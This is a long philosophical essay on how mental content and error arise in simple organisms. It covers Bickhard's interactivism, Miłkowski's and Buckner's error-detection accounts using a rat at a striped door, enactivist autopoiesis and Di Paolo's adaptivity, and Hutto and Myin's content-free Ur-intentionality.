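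Suppose a rat has learned to find food behind a striped door. When it sees the door, it enters a state that indicates it can push through and eat. Doing so will work only if the door is unlocked, the food is still there, and so on. For Bickhard, these conditions are the state's content. They are implicit in the indication rather than represented one by one, and nobody could list them all.

If the rat pushes through and finds a bare floor, its indication was false. The rat can also register the failure, because its own activity did not go as the state indicated. It can then try another door, and it may react differently to stripes next time.

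On this account, the rat's visual response to the stripes sorts situations into those where the rat should expect food and those where it shouldn't, but it has no content of its own. Bickhard calls this kind of response "contact" and thinks most theories confuse it with content. Neander, for instance, takes the frog's signal to represent the small dark thing that triggers it. Bickhard counts that response as contact only, and holds that the content concerns what the frog can do next.

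Bickhard also uses system-detectable error to argue against his rivals. Animals learn from their mistakes, so they must be able to detect them, and any theory that makes this impossible is false. He thinks Millikan's theory does. If a state's content depends on evolutionary history, an animal has no access to that content. Even if it had access, it would need another representation to compare the content with what is actually there. He likens this to the old sceptical argument that nobody can step outside their own mind to check their beliefs against the world. Predictions avoid the problem because the animal only has to act and see whether things go as predicted.

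This argument sets too high a standard for Millikan's theory. To learn from a mistake, an animal has to register that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't have to know what its states mean. The rat in the example doesn't know what its states mean either. It has no list of the conditions that its indication presupposed, and it can't tell from the bare floor whether another rat took the food or nobody put any there. On the interactivist account, the rat has no better access to its content than the frog has on Millikan's. *I err therefore I think* (2019), Krystyna Bielecka's summary of her book on misrepresentation, makes the more defensible objection that Fodor, Dretske and Millikan allow for error but do not explain how a system could detect it. They could fill this gap by adding a mechanism for checking, without changing their accounts of content.

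### A rat evaluating its route

In *Satisfaction conditions in anticipatory mechanisms*, Marcin Miłkowski (2015) looks for such a mechanism in real brains. He argues that rats' evaluation of possible routes gives some of their neural states satisfaction conditions, a term that covers both the truth conditions of expectations and the success conditions of goals. He is answering Hutto and Myin, who doubt that anything in an animal without language could have such conditions.

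A representational mechanism, in his sense, can refer to a target, identify some of the target's characteristics, and evaluate the quality of its information about the target. The last requirement excludes many devices that philosophers have been tempted to describe as representing something. A mousetrap that closes on someone's finger contains nothing that registers the mistake. The Watt governor steadies a steam engine with two heavy balls that swing outwards as the engine speeds up and close the steam valve. This is feedback, but the governor just responds to the engine's new speed and never evaluates the signal it previously sent to the valve. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail for the same reason.

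Miłkowski finds evaluation in rats, drawing on a proposal by the neuroscientists Matthijs van der Meer and David Redish. They propose that the hippocampal sweeps along the paths of a maze are one part of a process in which another region, the ventral striatum, evaluates the outcomes the rat could expect there, given what the rat currently wants.

At the striped door, the rat's brain would predict the place behind the door and the reward waiting there. If the rat goes through and finds nothing, it gets less reward than it expected. The ventral striatum signals the difference, which changes what the rat expects next time. The expectation was false, and a part of the rat's own brain registered it as a failure.

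Miłkowski treats the signal from the ventral striatum as a physical response to a difference between two quantities, not as a further representation. This avoids a regress. If the signal were a representation, then by his own standard something would have to evaluate it, and something else would have to evaluate that. Only the expectation has content, because it alone is evaluated.

The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Miłkowski acknowledges that little was known about how expectations become linked to particular actions, and later recordings of sweeps have not shown how this happens. He argues that the details matter little because he only needs to show that the best current theories of navigation include such representations. That is enough to show what *would* give a rat's states content, but whether rats fit that description depends on the details.

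His requirement also gives a principled reason for treating the rat differently from a laser that runs ahead of its driver. By this standard, the receiving laser anticipates but does not represent, because nothing in it checks whether its state matched what the driver went on to do.

### Where the revisions are heading

Bickhard and Miłkowski explain how a prediction can fail, but they say less about why the rat's state should be about food in particular. Cameron Buckner's theory mainly addresses that question. *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (Buckner 2022) begins with a dilemma for Dretske, who held that learning gives a state the function of indicating something. If indicating requires a perfect correlation during learning, the content is definite, but no error is possible until learning is over. Real animals make mistakes throughout learning and may go on improving for decades. If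 a weaker correlation is enough, errors can happen during learning, but then the state correlates to some degree with many things, and nothing in the animal's history selects one of them as its content.

Buckner proposes to look at where learning is taking the state. His model is a theory of the hippocampus by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers, which treats it as a network that learns to predict its own input:

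1. The network receives a stream of features that earlier brain areas have extracted from the senses. From the current features, it predicts the next ones.
2. It measures the difference between the predicted and the actual features.
3. It adjusts its connections so that similar errors become less likely. If two patterns that it treated alike lead to different outcomes, it pulls them apart. It also has too few internal units to memorise everything, so it merges patterns that lead to the same outcome.
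4. After many adjustments, each cluster of features approaches a stable arrangement, and a change that moves it away from there produces more errors. In a natural environment, the stable arrangements usually correspond to real kinds of thing, because the features of a duck, for example, tend to occur together.

According to Buckner, a state's content is whatever property the state would tend to indicate better if properly functioning error-correction changed it in its environment. The state can have this content long before learning is complete, provided it is already heading toward one stable arrangement rather than another.

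A simpler learning rule shows how this applies to the rat. Suppose every striped door so far has had food behind it, so the rat expects one unit of food whenever it sees stripes. From now on, only half of the striped doors have food, and those doors also smell of it. Each cue has a weight, which starts at 1 for stripes and 0 for smell, and the rat's prediction is the sum of the weights of the cues present. After each door, the weight of every cue that was present changes by 0.2 times the prediction error.

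| Door | Predicted | Found | Error | New weight of stripes | New weight of smell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, no smell | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Stripes and smell | 0.80 | 1 | +0.20 | 0.84 | 0.04 |

As the rat goes on meeting both kinds of door, the weight of stripes approaches 0, the weight of smell approaches 1, and the errors stop. In the rat's past, its state correlated equally well with stripes and with food, so those correlations don't determine which of the two the state was about. The revisions distinguish the two, because they make the state follow food instead of stripes. On Buckner's theory, the state was therefore already about food when the rat opened the first of these doors, and its expectation there was false.

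But the example also shows that looking forward doesn't always reduce the candidates to one, even though it reduces their number. In this maze, food and the smell of food always occur together, so the finished state would indicate both. If a door smelled of food but had none behind it, the revisions would continue and might separate them too. If the rat's environment has no such door, nothing in the definition favours "food" over "smell of food".

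Buckner has to explain how a state can be wrong now by a standard that lies in the future. He denies that the future plays any part in detecting the error. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers because it has associated these with ducks before. When they fail to appear, it detects the error using only its present senses and existing associations, without any information about what its state will eventually track. The future matters only to someone stating the content, in the way that a ball rolling down a bowl is heading for the bottom although the bottom does not pull on it.

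Buckner's best example is his own daughter, who at three saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. If she meant by "kitty" everything she was disposed to call one, she was right. It is more natural to say that she meant cats and made a mistake, because we expect her to learn the difference. Buckner accepts that in a different environment a representation like hers might come to represent tigers. This has the odd consequence that moving a child to a place with many tigers and no cats could change what her idea of a kitty is about before she has learned anything there.

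Buckner also helped run an experiment with ravens, which hide food and take more care when a rival is watching. The ravens first learned to spy through a peephole and steal food that they had seen an experimenter hide. Later they hid food themselves next to a room from which they could hear recordings of another raven. When the peephole was open, they behaved as they did when a rival was in plain view, although they could see no other bird. Buckner concludes that they had represented *seeing* all along, not just the direction of a rival's gaze, since no gaze was visible in the test. The result is good evidence that ravens can connect a new cue with an old expectation. It doesn't show that they represented seeing before the peephole training, because they might have acquired that content during it. One has to accept the forward-looking theory first to describe the earlier state as already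 being about seeing.

Buckner's theory differs most from teleosemantics over creatures that can't learn from their errors. On a consumer-based teleosemantic theory, past success alone makes the frog's signal mean "fly" or "food". Buckner assumes that a frog will keep snapping at small metal pellets however often it catches one. If so, its signal isn't coming to track flies more closely, and it lacks the kind of content his theory describes. The two theories largely agree about the rat with the striped door, because food explains why the rat's expectation was useful in the past, and the rat's revisions make that expectation track food more closely.

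### Whether a mismatch is a falsehood

All three theories rely on a system that compares one internal signal with another. A critic can object that a difference between the signals does not make either of them false. A thermostat compares a setting with a reading, and a robot can scan its data for accidental changes. Miłkowski himself uses the robot to show that checking for differences is not enough for representation, because one can fully explain the scan without mentioning anything the data are about.

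He replies that a reward signal is different because it has biological significance. A thirsty rat could predict that it will die if it doesn't drink. If it stayed where it was and grew thirstier, its predictions would be accurate until it died. But real rats look for water, so the brain does more than reduce mismatches between signals. To explain what it does, we have to mention water, thirst and the animal's survival.

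This reply explains why a mismatch matters to the rat, but mismatch and falsehood are still different. If someone puts a realistic plastic pellet behind the door, the rat's expectation of food is false, although nothing conflicts with it until the rat takes a bite. If the food is there but the rat can't smell it because of an infection, a mismatch occurs even though the expectation is true. A mismatch is therefore only evidence of falsehood. Bickhard can accept this, because on his account the truth of an indication depends on whether the interaction *would* succeed, even if the animal never attempts it. But then the possibility of success or failure gives the state its correctness conditions, and the animal's ability to detect a failure is an additional capacity.

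Buckner gives detection a larger role, but allows that a single error signal may lead the animal to make a bad change. A bad change produces more errors, so it tends not to last. The trend over many corrections is what counts, and a blocked nose on one afternoon will not alter it.

### Which mismatches matter

Miłkowski's appeal to biological significance suggests that these theories need functions. The rat's brain contains many differences between signals, and only some of them are errors. A natural view is that the errors are the differences that some mechanism has the function of reducing.

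The theories' defenders largely accept this. *Error Detection and Representational Mechanisms*, a chapter by Bielecka and Miłkowski, defends an openly teleosemantic view on which such mechanisms have the biological function of representing. Buckner's definition applies only to error-correction that is functioning properly. He needs this restriction because a brain injury might make a rat's revisions move steadily away from food, and without a standard of proper functioning, its states would then be about whatever they were drifting towards. If proper functioning comes from selection, content again depends on the past, and Davidson's Swampman would have no forward-looking content however well he learned.

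Bickhard also says that the notion of anticipation depends on function, but he denies that functions come from past selection. In *The Interactivist Model*, he argues that to serve a function is to help sustain a process that would otherwise run down. A candle flame sustains itself in a simple way, by melting its wax and drawing in fresh air. A bacterium does more, because it can switch between swimming and tumbling as conditions change. An animal's indications serve a function because they help it select actions that keep it alive.

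Bickhard objects to selected functions with a variant of Swampman in which a lion comes into existence by chance as an exact copy of one in a zoo. Only the zoo lion's organs would have selected functions, but both animals would work in the same way, so he concludes that such functions have no causal effect on anything. The same reasoning would count against Buckner's theory, because two children who are now identical but live in different environments could differ in what their ideas are heading for, and so in content. Anyone attracted to Buckner's theory should therefore hesitate to reject teleosemantics on this ground.

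### Creatures that never check

If content requires detectable error, a creature that never checks its predictions has no content. Bielecka argued in her doctoral thesis, *Znaczenie pojęcia błędnych reprezentacji w teoriach reprezentacji umysłowych*, that a system can represent only if it can detect errors in its own representations. In a later paper, *Representation and rationality*, she and Miłkowski grant that frogs may be unable to detect such errors, at least about the things they snap at.

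*Error detection is not necessary for representation* argues that requiring error detection is unmotivated and too strong, because it excludes representations that scientists posit to explain visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two lines of equal length look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. A natural explanation is that the visual system represents one line as longer. The lines still look unequal no matter how often we measure them, so the visual system seems unable to detect its mistake.

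A defender can reply that the *person* detects the error, with a ruler. This works if the requirement applies to whole creatures, but then a state could have content because of an ability that belongs to quite different parts of the creature. The reply also doesn't cover an animal that has the same illusion and can't measure anything.

Buckner has a better reply, because he distinguishes several tiers of content and his theory covers only one of them. Natural selection may give states a basic kind of content, and simple associative learning another. His theory concerns a third kind, which arises when a creature revises its states in response to failed predictions. A frog's signal or an early visual state could then have content of a simpler kind. Buckner also needs the simpler tiers because the features that his network predicts, such as quacking, already have content from them. Learning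 from prediction error therefore builds new content out of older content, so it can't be the source of all content.

### Whether checking requires looking ahead

Even if a creature did need to detect its own errors, it would not have to anticipate anything to do so. Miłkowski lists three ways a system might detect an error. It can predict a future input and compare the prediction with what arrives. It can begin an action that presupposes the success of an earlier one and find that the later action fails. Or it can compare independent sources of information. An animal that sees what looks like fruit but smells nothing can discover a conflict between sight and smell without predicting what comes next. Miłkowski therefore treats anticipatory mechanisms as one kind of representational mechanism. Bielecka's own model relies on checking whether representations cohere, and they can fail to cohere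 at a single moment.

Bickhard treats anticipation as necessary for representation, because he holds that all representation derives from indications of possible interactions. He would say that comparing sight with smell presupposes content, since the two signals can conflict only if each is already about the fruit. That is a fair objection to deriving content from comparison alone. But teleosemantics derives content from what each signal helped the animal's ancestors to do, and Bickhard's argument from detectable error doesn't rule this out.

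Interactivism also does not require a stand-in for a future situation. In Bickhard's terms, an indication that the rat can push through and eat is a claim that this action would work in the *present* situation. Whether the food is behind the door is already settled, and the future matters only because that is when the rat finds out. Someone could therefore accept Bickhard's whole account of content and still deny that the simplest intentional states represent what is not yet there.

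The case for sufficiency is better. If a creature predicts an outcome, acts on the prediction, registers a failure and revises the state that misled it, there is little reason to deny that the state had correctness conditions, provided that the whole arrangement has the function of getting such outcomes right. Prediction does not supply that function, but it does allow the creature to respond to its own mistakes as failures. Selected functions alone do not explain this ability, which Wu wanted an account of the richer kind of representation to explain.

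## How enactivism derives meaning from self-maintenance

Bickhard uses self-maintenance to explain functions, but he derives representation from what an animal expects of its own actions. Enactivists derive meaning from self-maintenance itself. They hold that things matter to an organism because it has to keep producing itself, and that this is true even of a single cell, whether or not the cell predicts anything.

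### Self-production and need

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, biologists working in Santiago in the early 1970s, wanted to explain what makes something alive without listing typical features such as growth and reproduction. They proposed that a living thing continually produces itself, and they called this self-production autopoiesis. In a cell, chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the reacting molecules together so that the reactions can continue.

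*Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela, 2002) defines an autopoietic system as a network of processes that make and break down components. The components continually regenerate the network that makes them, and they set the system apart as a unit. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it produces cars rather than car factories.

This definition doesn't mention goals, and Maturana and Varela originally denied that organisms have any. They classed cells as machines, meaning any system whose operation depends on how its parts are organised. Thompson (2004), in *Life and mind*, quotes them calling living things "purposeless systems".

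The philosopher Hans Jonas had meanwhile been developing a very different view of the same facts, starting from metabolism. A cell has to keep replacing its matter or it dies. Jonas called this "needful freedom", because the cell is free of any particular molecules but can't do without a supply of new ones. A stone needs nothing, because it continues to exist just by keeping the matter it has, so need first appears in nature with metabolism.

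Weber and Varela combined these two lines of thought with Immanuel Kant's idea that an organism is a "natural purpose", meaning that it is both the cause and the effect of itself. Its parts produce one another, and each exists for the sake of the others and of the whole. The parts of a watch also serve the whole, but a watchmaker produced them, and they serve the owner's purpose. Kant thought that humans have to understand organisms this way, but he did not conclude that organisms really have purposes.

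Weber and Varela think purpose belongs to the organism and not just to our way of thinking about it, because autopoiesis explains how matter can organise itself as Kant described. On their view, an organism's basic purpose is to maintain its own identity, and this gives it the further purpose of making sense of its surroundings by treating them as good or bad for its continuation.

In June 1999, Varela was "still quite suspicious" of talk about purposes and preferred to speak of sense-making, according to Thompson, who had pressed him on the point by email. Six months later, Varela wrote that one does recover a "full fledged teleology". Thompson thinks Varela's earlier and later views are compatible because a biologist can define autopoiesis without mentioning purposes, and purposes come in only when an actual self-producing system interacts with an environment.

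### Why sugar is food

The enactivists' standard example is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. It swims by rotating its flagella, long filaments that together work like a propeller. When the flagella stop rotating in coordination, the cell tumbles and ends up pointing in a random direction. Thompson, in *Living Ways of Sense Making*, describes how swimming and tumbling are enough to get it to the sugar. The bacterium registers whether the sugar concentration is rising or falling as it moves. It keeps going while the concentration rises, and when the concentration falls, it tumbles until it happens to point in a direction in which the concentration rises again.

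Sucrose is food for a bacterium because the bacterium's metabolism can use it to keep the cell going. It would not be food for an organism that couldn't digest it. That sucrose can form a gradient and pass through a membrane is a physical fact, but nothing in the molecule's structure makes it food. Varela said that the bacterium's world has a "surplus of significance" compared with the physical environment.

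In 2004, Thompson set out the reasoning in steps:

1. To be alive, in the minimal sense, is to be autopoietic.
2. An autopoietic system produces an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
3. Once there is such an individual, there is also a world for it, made up of the things it can interact with in its own way.
4. This world is the sense that the organism makes of its environment. Some things in it attract the organism and others repel it.
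5. Making sense of the environment in this way is a minimal form of cognition.

Food is food only in relation to an organism, but that relation alone doesn't show that food means anything to the organism. Petrol is fuel only in relation to certain engines, and it means nothing to them. The argument depends on the claim that an organism, unlike an engine, has something at stake.

The fourth step also conflates how a substance affects the organism's survival with how the organism responds to it, and these can differ. A poison that the bacterium can't detect is bad for it but doesn't repel it. A molecule that fits its sugar receptors but that it can't digest would attract it without being food. Swimming towards that molecule is a mistake if the molecule's significance depends on metabolism, but not if it depends only on the bacterium's response. Enactivists need survival to be the standard by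 which an organism's responses count as correct or mistaken, and self-production alone doesn't guarantee that it is.

### Di Paolo's adaptivity

In 2005, the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo identified a related gap in the definition of autopoiesis. A network either regenerates itself or doesn't, so a cell with food for a day and a cell with food for a minute are equally autopoietic. Nothing in the definition makes one living condition better than another, or implies that a cell will respond to danger before it falls apart.

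Chemists have made small vesicles whose reactions produce more of their own membrane and can repair breaks in it. Thompson counts them as minimally autopoietic, but they have no metabolism and don't adjust to changes around them as bacteria do. He concludes that autopoiesis is necessary but not sufficient for life, which revises the first step of his 2004 argument.

Di Paolo's remedy was adaptivity. He began with viability, the range of conditions within which the system can continue to exist. His definition can be broken into five clauses:

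1. Adaptivity is a capacity to regulate, in some circumstances, the system's own states and its relation to the environment. A cell might switch on an enzyme or swim somewhere else. It doesn't have to cope with every danger.
2. The capacity matters when the system's state is close enough to the limit of viability. A cell with ample reserves may do nothing.
3. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the limit from those that lead away from it, and acts accordingly.
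4. As a result, it turns the dangerous tendencies into safe ones, or at least makes them less dangerous.
5. Its later states therefore don't arrive at the limit while still moving outwards. The system can come right up to the limit as long as it isn't about to cross it.

Suppose a cell has 10 units of stored energy and uses 2 a minute. If it takes in nothing, it will run out in 5 minutes. The table compares a cell that does nothing with two that register the decline and find food within two minutes.

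| Time | No response | Takes in 1.5 a minute | Takes in 3 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 minutes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 minutes | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 4.5 | 9 |

The cell that takes in 3 units a minute has reversed the trend. The one that takes in 1.5 is still losing half a unit a minute and will run out after 14 minutes, but it has gained time to find more. All three cells are autopoietic as long as their stores last, and the one that does nothing differs from the other two only in lacking adaptivity.

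### Sensing a trend without representing its end

An adaptive cell acts before its store runs out, but it doesn't need a stand-in for that future event. Adaptivity therefore only seems to support the view that intentionality begins with a stand-in for what is not yet there. At the end of the second minute the cell's store is 6 units, down from 7 half a minute earlier. A mechanism that compares the two amounts can register that the store is falling, which is a fact about the present, without anything in the cell corresponding to an empty store at the end of the fifth minute.

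If food drifts past the cell in the third minute anyway, a prediction that the store would be empty by the fifth minute would be false, but it would still be true that the store was falling when the cell responded. Di Paolo's definition requires only that the cell respond to the fall. Only an observer explaining why the response is useful has to mention that the store was heading towards empty.

The comparison does require some trace of the recent past, because a bacterium climbing a gradient can detect a rising concentration only if its present state still depends on the concentration a moment earlier. Someone who counts any internal trace of an absent thing as a representation could say that the bacterium represents something absent, though only a past concentration.

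According to Di Paolo (2009), some adaptive systems respond only after something harmful has happened, while others can foresee and prevent it. Adaptivity therefore does not require foresight. This puts him at odds with Sims, who holds that a response that merely corrects a disturbance is a reflex without intentionality. On Di Paolo's account, shivering could be sense-making if it reverses a dangerous fall in temperature.

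Di Paolo's third clause is also stricter than Sims's rule in one respect, because it requires a response to the direction of change. The response alone doesn't meet this requirement in the yeast that prepared for galactose whenever glucose was low, whether or not the level was falling.

If the enactivists are right, proto-intentionality doesn't require representing what is not yet present. But their account is still more closely tied to the future than teleosemantics is. A frog's signal can mean "fly" without any reference to what will happen next, whereas an adaptive system has to be sensitive to whether its situation is getting better or worse.

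### Precariousness and time

Adaptivity presupposes a limit to avoid, which enactivists explain by saying that living processes are precarious. Thompson, who takes the notion from Di Paolo, explains that each process in a living network would run down without the others, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. If a cell breaks open, its metabolism stops and its molecules disperse into the surrounding water. Di Paolo does not regard precariousness as a defect, because a system that could never fall apart would have no need to do anything, and nothing could be good or bad for its survival.

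Jonas concluded from this that an organism's present condition involves a future in which it either gets what it needs or doesn't, because it is always short of something it will need to continue. He held that life "faces outward only because" it "faces forward". On this view, an organism is open to its surroundings because it needs something from them. Thompson once seemed to agree that time comes first, but he now thinks neither time nor space is more basic, because metabolism also needs a boundary in space before it can have any rhythm.

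Jonas's claim resembles the anticipation view, but it brings in the future through what the cell needs. A cell that will die without sugar needs it whether or not anything inside the cell registers the need. Its condition is related to something absent, like the seed in Deacon's account, but no part of it has to stand in for the absent thing. The need is also fairly unspecific, since sucrose would meet it but so would the amino acid aspartate, on which these bacteria can also feed. An explanation of why the cell is heading for one of them has to appeal to its receptors and movements.

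### Circles, arrows and candle flames

Maturana never adopted Varela's later view. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, side with him and argue that self-production gives no reason to attribute purposes to organisms. Enactivists appeal to the loop that connects sensing and moving, in which a bacterium's movements and what it senses depend on each other. But this loop runs through the receptors, the flagella and the surrounding water, and nothing in its structure makes the other parts directed at the water. Villalobos and Ward suggest that we think of the bacterium as directed at its environment because we observe it from there. Maturana even said that a living system, considered as a closed loop, has no inside or outside.

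Enactivists also point out that an organism responds to some features of its environment and ignores others. Villalobos and Ward reply that a candle flame does too. It needs oxygen, and argon doesn't contribute to its burning. But nobody thinks the flame seeks or values oxygen. If neither a closed loop nor selectivity implies a purpose, enactivists have to explain why the two together would imply one.

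Villalobos and Ward set adaptivity aside. This is a serious omission, because adaptivity gives the enactivist an answer to the argument about circles. Thompson compares an organism to a bird gliding on the wind. The bird and the air affect each other, but only the bird adjusts the interaction for its own sake. Likewise, the bacterium changes how often it tumbles, while the water does nothing to preserve the gradient. One part of the loop therefore regulates the rest, so picking it out isn't arbitrary. The candle flame, by contrast, doesn't regulate its interaction with its surroundings and merely shrinks when oxygen runs short.

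Behaviour that looks like regulation can occur without life. *The Challenge of Normativity* (2025) discusses experiments in which researchers put metal beads in a shallow dish of oil and applied 26,000 volts. Within a minute the beads formed a branching tree. These trees repair themselves when damaged, move towards sources of charge and change shape to get round obstacles, as if they were trying to survive. A simpler explanation is that the system tends towards states that produce entropy faster, and the tree is such a state.

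An enactivist can say that the tree isn't a living individual because it doesn't produce its own beads. Villalobos and Ward could then ask why producing one's own parts should matter so much. The best answer seems to be that self-production explains whose limit is at issue. When a bacterium regulates its intake, it preserves the system that does the regulating, so the standard of success belongs to the bacterium. But a sceptic can still describe everything the bacterium does without using the word "good", and adaptivity doesn't show that this description leaves anything out.

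Jonas thought that it does leave something out, and that we know this because we experience wanting to go on living and so can recognise the same thing in other organisms. In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science*, Villalobos and Ward call this reasoning anthropomorphic and argue that it puts enactivism at odds with science. In reply, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity* maintains that enactivists do offer a scientific justification for talking about purposes; *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT* argues that the charge is ambiguous and could equally apply to Villalobos and Ward's own position; and *Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* suggests that some anthropomorphism is compatible with the life sciences.

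Thompson defends Jonas by arguing that a mind with no body, even one that knew the position of every particle, would not recognise an organism as an organism. This may be true, but it concerns how we come to have the concept of an organism, and it doesn't show that a bacterium has anything like our wish to live. If enactivists have a scientific justification, it has to come from what organisms do, and adaptivity seems a better basis for it than Jonas's appeal to experience.

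### Whether the only norm is to stay alive

Even if organisms have standards of their own, those standards may be very limited. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, objects that enactivist norms only forbid leaving the viable range and don't favour any condition within it over another. An organism may change for the better while restoring itself, but on this account the improvement is luck, because it aimed only at restoration. Barrett doubts that such norms could explain creativity or enjoyment.

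Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, in *The only wrong cell is the dead one*, go further and question whether the norms are needed at all. They argue that dispositions can explain some living processes more clearly than norms can. Salt, for example, is disposed to dissolve in water, but it doesn't dissolve correctly or incorrectly. If the only thing a cell can do wrong is die, a biologist could describe its behaviour in the same way.

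Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, respond by allowing for degrees of failure that a living system can reverse. They simulate a simple metabolism and ask, for each condition it might be in, how much more food it would need to return to the viable region. They call the resulting map of better and worse conditions a normative field. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, later used the idea to explain what it is for part of an organism to malfunction.

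The earlier example shows how this allows for degrees of failure. A cell that uses 2 units a minute and takes in 0.5 needs at least another 1.5 to match what it uses. A cell that takes in 1.5 needs only another 0.5. Both are alive and failing, but the first is worse off. A cell can therefore go wrong without being dead, which answers Heras-Escribano and colleagues on that point.

This measure doesn't fully answer Barrett. A cell that takes in 2 units a minute and one that takes in 5 both need nothing more, so they rank equally. Yet Thompson says that bacteria swim up a sugar gradient because more sugar is better for them. An enactivist could reply that a larger reserve lasts longer if the supply fails, since 20 units would keep the cell going for 10 minutes and 10 units for only 5. That is a good reason for a well-fed cell to keep climbing, but it depends on shortages that may never come,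 and Di Paolo's definition deals with trends that are already under way.

An organism can also have a norm without following it. High levels of radiation are deadly to people, but we can't sense them, so the fact that we ought to avoid them doesn't guide what we do. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the mechanism that moves the system up the food gradient is separate from the metabolism that makes food valuable, and they concede that such a system follows its norms blindly. *The Challenge of Normativity* draws a more positive lesson from the model, that a simple organism might manage by following something it can detect, such as a food gradient, as a proxy for what keeps it alive.

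This seems the right way to think about the bacterium, but it raises the same problem as the frog. The bacterium's behaviour tracks the molecules that fit its receptors, while its metabolism explains why those molecules matter. Enactivists therefore also have to say whether the bacterium is directed at sugar, at food or at its own survival, and self-maintenance doesn't obviously settle which.

### Whether living is already a kind of thinking

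Maturana wrote in 1970 that living is a process of cognition. The philosopher Margaret Boden objects that this confuses cognition with adaptation, because an organism can be well suited to its environment without knowing anything about it. In 2004, Thompson replied that every living thing is adapted just by being alive, whereas cognition is the activity that keeps it that way. The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why that activity should count as cognition.

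Enactivists also apply the account well beyond cells. Weber and Varela admit that a whole animal isn't autopoietic in the way a cell is, but say its nervous system gives it a different kind of identity. For such cases, Di Paolo and Thompson (2012) use the broader notion of autonomy, which Varela introduced as a generalisation of autopoiesis. An autonomous system consists of processes that depend on one another to continue, even if it doesn't make its own material parts. By this standard, enactivists count immune systems and ecosystems as autonomous, and some include habits. As the notion broadens, it becomes less plausible that every autonomous system has a point of view. An ecosystem can collapse, but it isn't clear that anything is good or bad *for the ecosystem* in the way sugar is good for a bacterium.

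Some writers go further and attribute consciousness to cells. The biologist Lynn Margulis spoke of "microbial consciousness", and Weber and Varela say life is always subjective. Thompson is more cautious. He thinks being conscious of something involves being able to form intentions about it, and that awareness of oneself probably requires a nervous system. A bacterium can make sense of its surroundings without having subjective experience.

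By 2011, Thompson had also stopped simply equating life with cognition. He now says that living is sense-making and that cognition is one kind of sense-making. In this stricter sense, a cognitive creature is directed at an object as a single thing that appears in many ways, as someone looking at a cube takes it to have sides that are out of view. A bacterium isn't directed at sugar in this way, but it is open to its environment, responds to some conditions as better than others, and turns towards the better ones. Thompson regards these abilities as the source of intentionality. If he is right, organisms were directed at things long before any of them could grasp that an object has hidden sides.

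## Whether a creature can be directed at things without content

Enactivists hold that a bacterium is directed at sugar, and teleosemanticists hold that a frog's signal means "fly". Only the second claim implies that something inside the creature can be true or false. Hutto and Myin accept most of the teleosemantic account of the frog but deny that it has states that are true or false of flies. In their view, the frog is directed at flies because its snapping was selected for catching them.

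### The hard problem of content

A naturalistic theory has to build content out of things that the sciences already recognise, without assuming any meaning at the start. Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, call the difficulty of doing this the hard problem of content. Their case against teleosemantics runs as follows:

1. Natural information is covariance. The number of rings in a tree trunk carries information about the tree's age because the two vary together.
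2. Covariance is neither true nor false. The rings don't make a claim about the tree's age, and the age carries information about the rings just as much as the rings do about the age.
3. Selection can give an animal's inner states the function of guiding its responses to certain things, which thereby become its targets.
4. Selection doesn't settle how the animal describes its targets. In Fodor's words, Darwin "cares how many flies you eat", but not under what description you eat them.
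5. A state has content only if it represents its target as being a certain way, so that the state can be true or false.
6. Covariance and selection therefore don't add up to content, and creatures that have nothing more are directed at things without having content about them.

This means giving up either the naturalistic explanation of content or the idea that basic minds have content. Hutto and Myin give up the latter.

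One might object to the fourth step that "fly", "food" and "small dark thing" don't compete, since the frog's signal could have a single content that includes all of them. Hutto and Myin reply that being able to assign a content to the frog doesn't show that it has one. If the history of frogs and the present links between frogs and flies already explain the snapping, content adds nothing to the explanation.

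### Keeping selection and dropping meaning

In *Evolving Enactivism*, Hutto and Myin propose to repair teleosemantics by keeping its account of how an organism comes to have a target and dropping its claims about truth. They call the result teleosemiotics and the directedness it explains Ur-intentionality.

A frog that snaps at a metal pellet has still gone wrong, because it hasn't done what snapping is for. But as Soutif and Márquez (2021) write in *On Ur-intentionality*, "where there is no take, there is no mistake". The frog never took the pellet to be a fly or anything else, so it hasn't believed anything false.

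They also point out that Ur-intentionality doesn't depend on how one describes the target. If frogs target flies, and flies are the insects the pond's owner most dislikes, then frogs target the insects the owner most dislikes. A person's beliefs do depend on the description, because someone can believe there are flies on the pond without believing anything about its owner.

Hutto and Myin allow that flies may look or feel a certain way to the frog, but deny that this gives the frog's experience any content. They also argue that a creature without content can act flexibly and adapt to its circumstances, so it need not be a mere stimulus-response mechanism.

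### Whether content begins with social practices

If basic minds have no content, the content of human beliefs must have another source. In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) propose to explain how content arose rather than identify it with a natural relation. They trace it to shared practices, especially making claims. Someone who tells her companions that there is water behind the hill is held to a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on what any of them think.

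Social accounts of content seem circular. Taking part in a social practice requires cognition, and cognition requires intentionality, so if intentionality always requires content, the first participants must already have had content. Ur-intentionality, which is directedness without content, avoids this circularity because creatures without content could have started the practices. *The Primacy of Skilled Intentionality* (Kiverstein and Rietveld, 2015) reconstructs how this might have happened. Evolution and learning set an animal up to respond to certain things, and animals in a social group can also set one another up to respond to new things, which could lead to learning words.

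Hutto and Satne leave much of this outline for others to fill in. *Towards Explanation of the Natural Origins of Content* suggests using the psychologist Michael Tomasello's hypothesis of shared intentionality, which traces distinctively human thinking to the ability to share goals and attention.

The hardest step is from conformity to truth, as Kiverstein and Rietveld show with an argument from Haugeland. If following a rule properly means doing what the community does, the community as a whole can't get it wrong. But it can be wrong about whether there is water behind the hill. So explaining how people come to agree does not yet explain how their claims come to be true or false.

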